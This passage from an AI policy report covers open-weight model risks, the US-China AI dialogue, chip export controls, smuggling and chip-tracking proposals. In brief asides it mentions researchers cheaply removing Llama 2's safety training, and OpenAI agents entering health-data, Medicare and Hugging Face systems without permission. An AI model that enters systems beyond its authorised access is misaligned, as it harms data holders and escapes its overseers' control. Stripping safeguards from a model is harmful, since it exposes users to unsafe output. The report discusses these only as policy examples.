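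Users can remove other safeguards just as easily. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics chip and less than $200. China can still punish a company that offers an altered model to the Chinese public without a filing. It has no such control over a user in Brazil, just as the United States has none over people running copies of Llama.

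How much this matters depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a gap of about one year. Because the methods differ, these estimates don't show that the gap shrank by nine months, but both are short compared with the time it takes to pass a law.

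Suppose a government requires developers of closed models to test each new model for safety for six months before release. If open models are a year behind, the tests finish six months before anyone can download something similar. If they are three months behind, a comparable open model is available halfway through the tests, and the delay mostly gives foreign developers time to catch up. The government could still use the delay to repair vulnerable software, but it couldn't keep the capability from spreading.

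Both estimates could be too short. Developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, so an open model with matching scores may be worse at real work. Epoch also compares only published models, so if American companies keep their best systems for internal use, open models are further behind the true frontier than its index shows.

China is well placed to act before model weights go online, because many leading open-weight developers are Chinese. But it would have to test for dangerous capabilities before publication, and its current tests were designed for chatbots serving the Chinese public.

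### Washington and Beijing start talking

Chinese and American AI models can each cause harm in the other country, so both governments have some reason to share warnings. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one says "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

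On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. According to the Chinese account, there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

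The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check. The understanding covers military conduct and sets no requirements for developers.

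The incident channel could matter more for companies, but its details are just as unclear. Public statements didn't say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to warn each other.

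Experts differ on that threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's health data portal had entered a Chinese one, Triolo's threshold would have called for a warning, but Chan's probably would not have. Under either threshold, Washington could not have warned China until OpenAI noticed the intrusion and chose to report it, because no federal law required the company to report it.

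## Chip export controls, which act on what companies need

The US government can't order DeepSeek to test a model, but it can make the chips DeepSeek needs to train one harder to buy. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, even if they are made in Taiwan. The purpose is mainly military. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs the controls, says they restrict technology China could use to modernise its armed forces. Rules from December 2024 also aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

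### Why developers depend on so few suppliers

The American company Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, but it doesn't make them. The vast majority come from TSMC in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. TSMC needs machines from a handful of suppliers, above all the Dutch company ASML, and the chips need fast memory that comes mostly from South Korea. A few large companies buy most of the finished chips, to use themselves or to rent out. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

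Large training runs need thousands of these chips at once. The developer in the EU example, with 10,000 chips, needed about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. With 750 chips of the same speed, it would need 386 days. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, would take more than ten years, and the model would be obsolete by then.

Chinese chips aren't yet a full substitute for Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

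### How a control works

Officials rate a chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations it performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporters need a licence to send China chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower ones.

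Chip designers can respond to any threshold by making a chip that falls just below it. The 2022 rule also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800 for China, with slower connections but similar processing speed. In October 2023 the Bureau replaced connection speed with performance density, which is performance relative to a chip's area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Nvidia then designed the weaker H20. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before Washington required a licence for them too in April 2025.

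To get a licence, an exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which either presumes that it will refuse or judges each case on its merits. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory below a set speed. These include Nvidia's H200 but not its newer Blackwell chips. For each chip, shipments to China can't exceed half of those to American customers.

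The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. An independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips before export to check that they are no faster than the exporter claims, but nobody has to check what the buyer trains on them.

The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to chips made with American technology, even if they never enter the United States. Since November 2026, for example, a Taiwanese server maker has needed an American licence to sell 1,000 H200s to a Malaysian data centre, though neither company is American. TSMC and the server makers have good reason to obey, since Washington could cut off the American tools and chips they depend on.

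### The AI Diffusion Rule and its abandonment

The Biden administration's last attempt at a worldwide system of chip controls was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to the Allies' rationing in the First World War. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while countries under a US arms embargo could buy none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel and Poland, could buy chips up to a national cap. Data-centre companies could get a separate allowance if they met security conditions.

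Under the rule, exporters would also need permission to send many countries the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The same requirement would apply to some weights produced abroad on American-designed chips. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries had a broad exception. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time someone published a stronger open one.

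This rule governed where a model could go and how its holders had to protect it, but required no safety tests. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced shortly before then that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The administration argued that the rule would burden American companies and treat friendly countries as second-class. The formal repeal on 19 November 2026 removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

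### Selling the H200, then closing the rental route

Policy towards China itself loosened in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% fee, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, argues that this could spare China a wait of almost two years, because Huawei didn't plan a chip of similar performance until late 2027.

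By 11 May 2026, the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, according to Lau and colleagues, who note that the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by that date, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. Beijing's pressure on companies to avoid Nvidia chips may be part of the reason.

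Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they weren't able to buy, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other restricted countries. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chinese companies can still rent smaller amounts, which are useful for running models and small experiments but far too little for frontier training. The limit applies to the combined total across linked sites, so they can't get round it by renting 700 chips at each of several.

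The rule applies even if the immediate customer is a Singaporean firm renting the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in a foreign data centre can also come under the rule if the operator starts renting them to a Chinese developer.

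### Three bills in the defence package

Congress may soon limit the administration's freedom to loosen the controls again. Negotiators have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, and Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad |
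| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, and apply American controls abroad if talks fail |

Eastland says the ban on Blackwell-class sales would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. In early December 2026, both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three have a much better chance of becoming law than most AI bills.

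In 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act. The politics changed after the press reported in autumn 2026 that US officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, of working for Chinese intelligence. She had close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. Beijing rejects the accusation, and no court has tested it.

### How many chips reached China anyway

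The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Partly from such listings, it estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though the figure could be anywhere from the low tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two estimates aren't independent, because Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

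Epoch's range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If half of those reached China, and investigators and journalists detected a quarter of all chips smuggled there, the total would be 600,000. If they detected only a tenth, it would be 1.5 million.

Most of the allegations remain unproven. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 90% of Epoch's list. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. By contrast, a plea deal in the case of Hao Global, a much smaller company, covers 1,776 chips.

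Trade records add indirect evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in how the two countries record goods that pass through a third country. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. That number is tiny, but it includes only purchases whose records named the chips.

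Commerce approved 880,000 H200 chips for China. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so if all the approved chips had shipped, they would have given China more computing power than all the smuggled chips combined, by Epoch's middle estimate.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to late 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia didn't count. Megaspeed also rented much of its equipment to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Such rentals were generally legal before the November rule.

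American officials opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026. Companies on the list need a licence for American goods and will probably not get one. The listing reflects the department's judgement of risk and is not a finding of guilt. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but hasn't charged Megaspeed, which says it complies with export law.

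The delay is a better-established failure than the smuggling. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025 and had held off listing DeepSeek. A control that depends on blacklisting suspicious buyers works badly if officials take about two years to act on a suspicion.

### Whether the controls held Chinese developers back

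Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek said that the model had less general knowledge than leading closed models because its training had used less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American rivals could put far more into research. These complaints fit the hardware figures, although a company that is behind has some reason to blame an embargo. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including China's own chips.

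China's models are closer to the frontier than would be expected from a sevenfold gap in hardware. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first rule.

These figures don't show how far behind China would be without the controls. Its six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, so they might not have been able to afford American-sized clusters even without the controls. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody can say with much confidence by how many months.

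Critics think the controls will backfire. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to restrict satellite exports, which encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He fears chip controls will have the same effect, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Huawei's total output is still much smaller than Nvidia's, but the argument is about the long term, and China would be easier to influence if it still wanted American chips.

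### What this can do for safety

Chip controls take effect before training starts, earlier than almost any other rule on AI. But officials decide mainly by who the buyer is, not how careful it is. A Chinese developer that tests every model for dangerous biological knowledge is refused chips just like one that tests nothing, so the controls give it no reason to test more. A shortage of chips could even discourage testing, because tests use chips that the developer could use for training or serving customers.

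Governments could attach safety duties to chip exports. The Diffusion Rule offered foreign data-centre companies more chips if they met security conditions, and a future rule could require those companies' customers to test frontier models. No such requirement currently exists.

The controls also do very little about American developers, which don't need an export licence for chips they use in the United States. The controls could not have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. Supporters can argue that a bigger lead over China gives American companies time to be careful. Anthropic's current policy does make a pause more likely if the company has a significant lead, but its closest competitors include OpenAI and Google, which can buy the same chips.

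### Using chips to supervise developers

Governments could also use chips to find out what developers are doing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with potential for malicious use. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that officials need a scheme like this to know how China uses American computing power.

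A reporting duty could cover domestic customers too. A cloud provider knows who rents its chips, how many and for how long, without reading their data. If a customer uses 10,000 chips for 29 days, a regulator can infer that it may have trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and can check this against the developer's own reports, like those the 2023 US order required. The regulator can't infer what the model can do, or be sure that the customer was training a model rather than serving users. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves.

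Some of the systems for monitoring chips are already being set up abroad. Under the November rule, American companies that receive chips in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, must report monthly. Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

The Chip Security Act would add location checks. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but officials would then know to look for it. The check wouldn't catch a Chinese company that rented the chip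 over the internet.

The Semiconductor Industry Association has called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall. That objection is weaker now that Nvidia has said it will require many cloud customers outside the United States to use Nvidia software that can track chips for government audits.

A record of who rents chips reveals companies' plans to the government, and to competitors if it leaks. A high reporting threshold would limit this. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, renting 750 chips costs about $13 million a year, so most customers would never appear in the reports. Foreign buyers may still distrust a chip that sends information to the US government. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features and "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied building. Compliance costs fall on the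 whole supply chain, including small data centres that now have to investigate who ultimately owns their customers.

As training methods improve, developers will eventually be able to match today's frontier models with too few chips for a cloud provider to report. DeepSeek's V3 was among the best open models when it came out, although its training used only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But the frontier is moving too, because the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year, according to Epoch AI. Limits on chips can therefore keep a developer behind the leaders even after it matches the models they have today. Reports on the largest clusters could help a regulator notice the first company to train a model with a new dangerous ability, but those reports would probably not cover many of the companies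 that copied it later.
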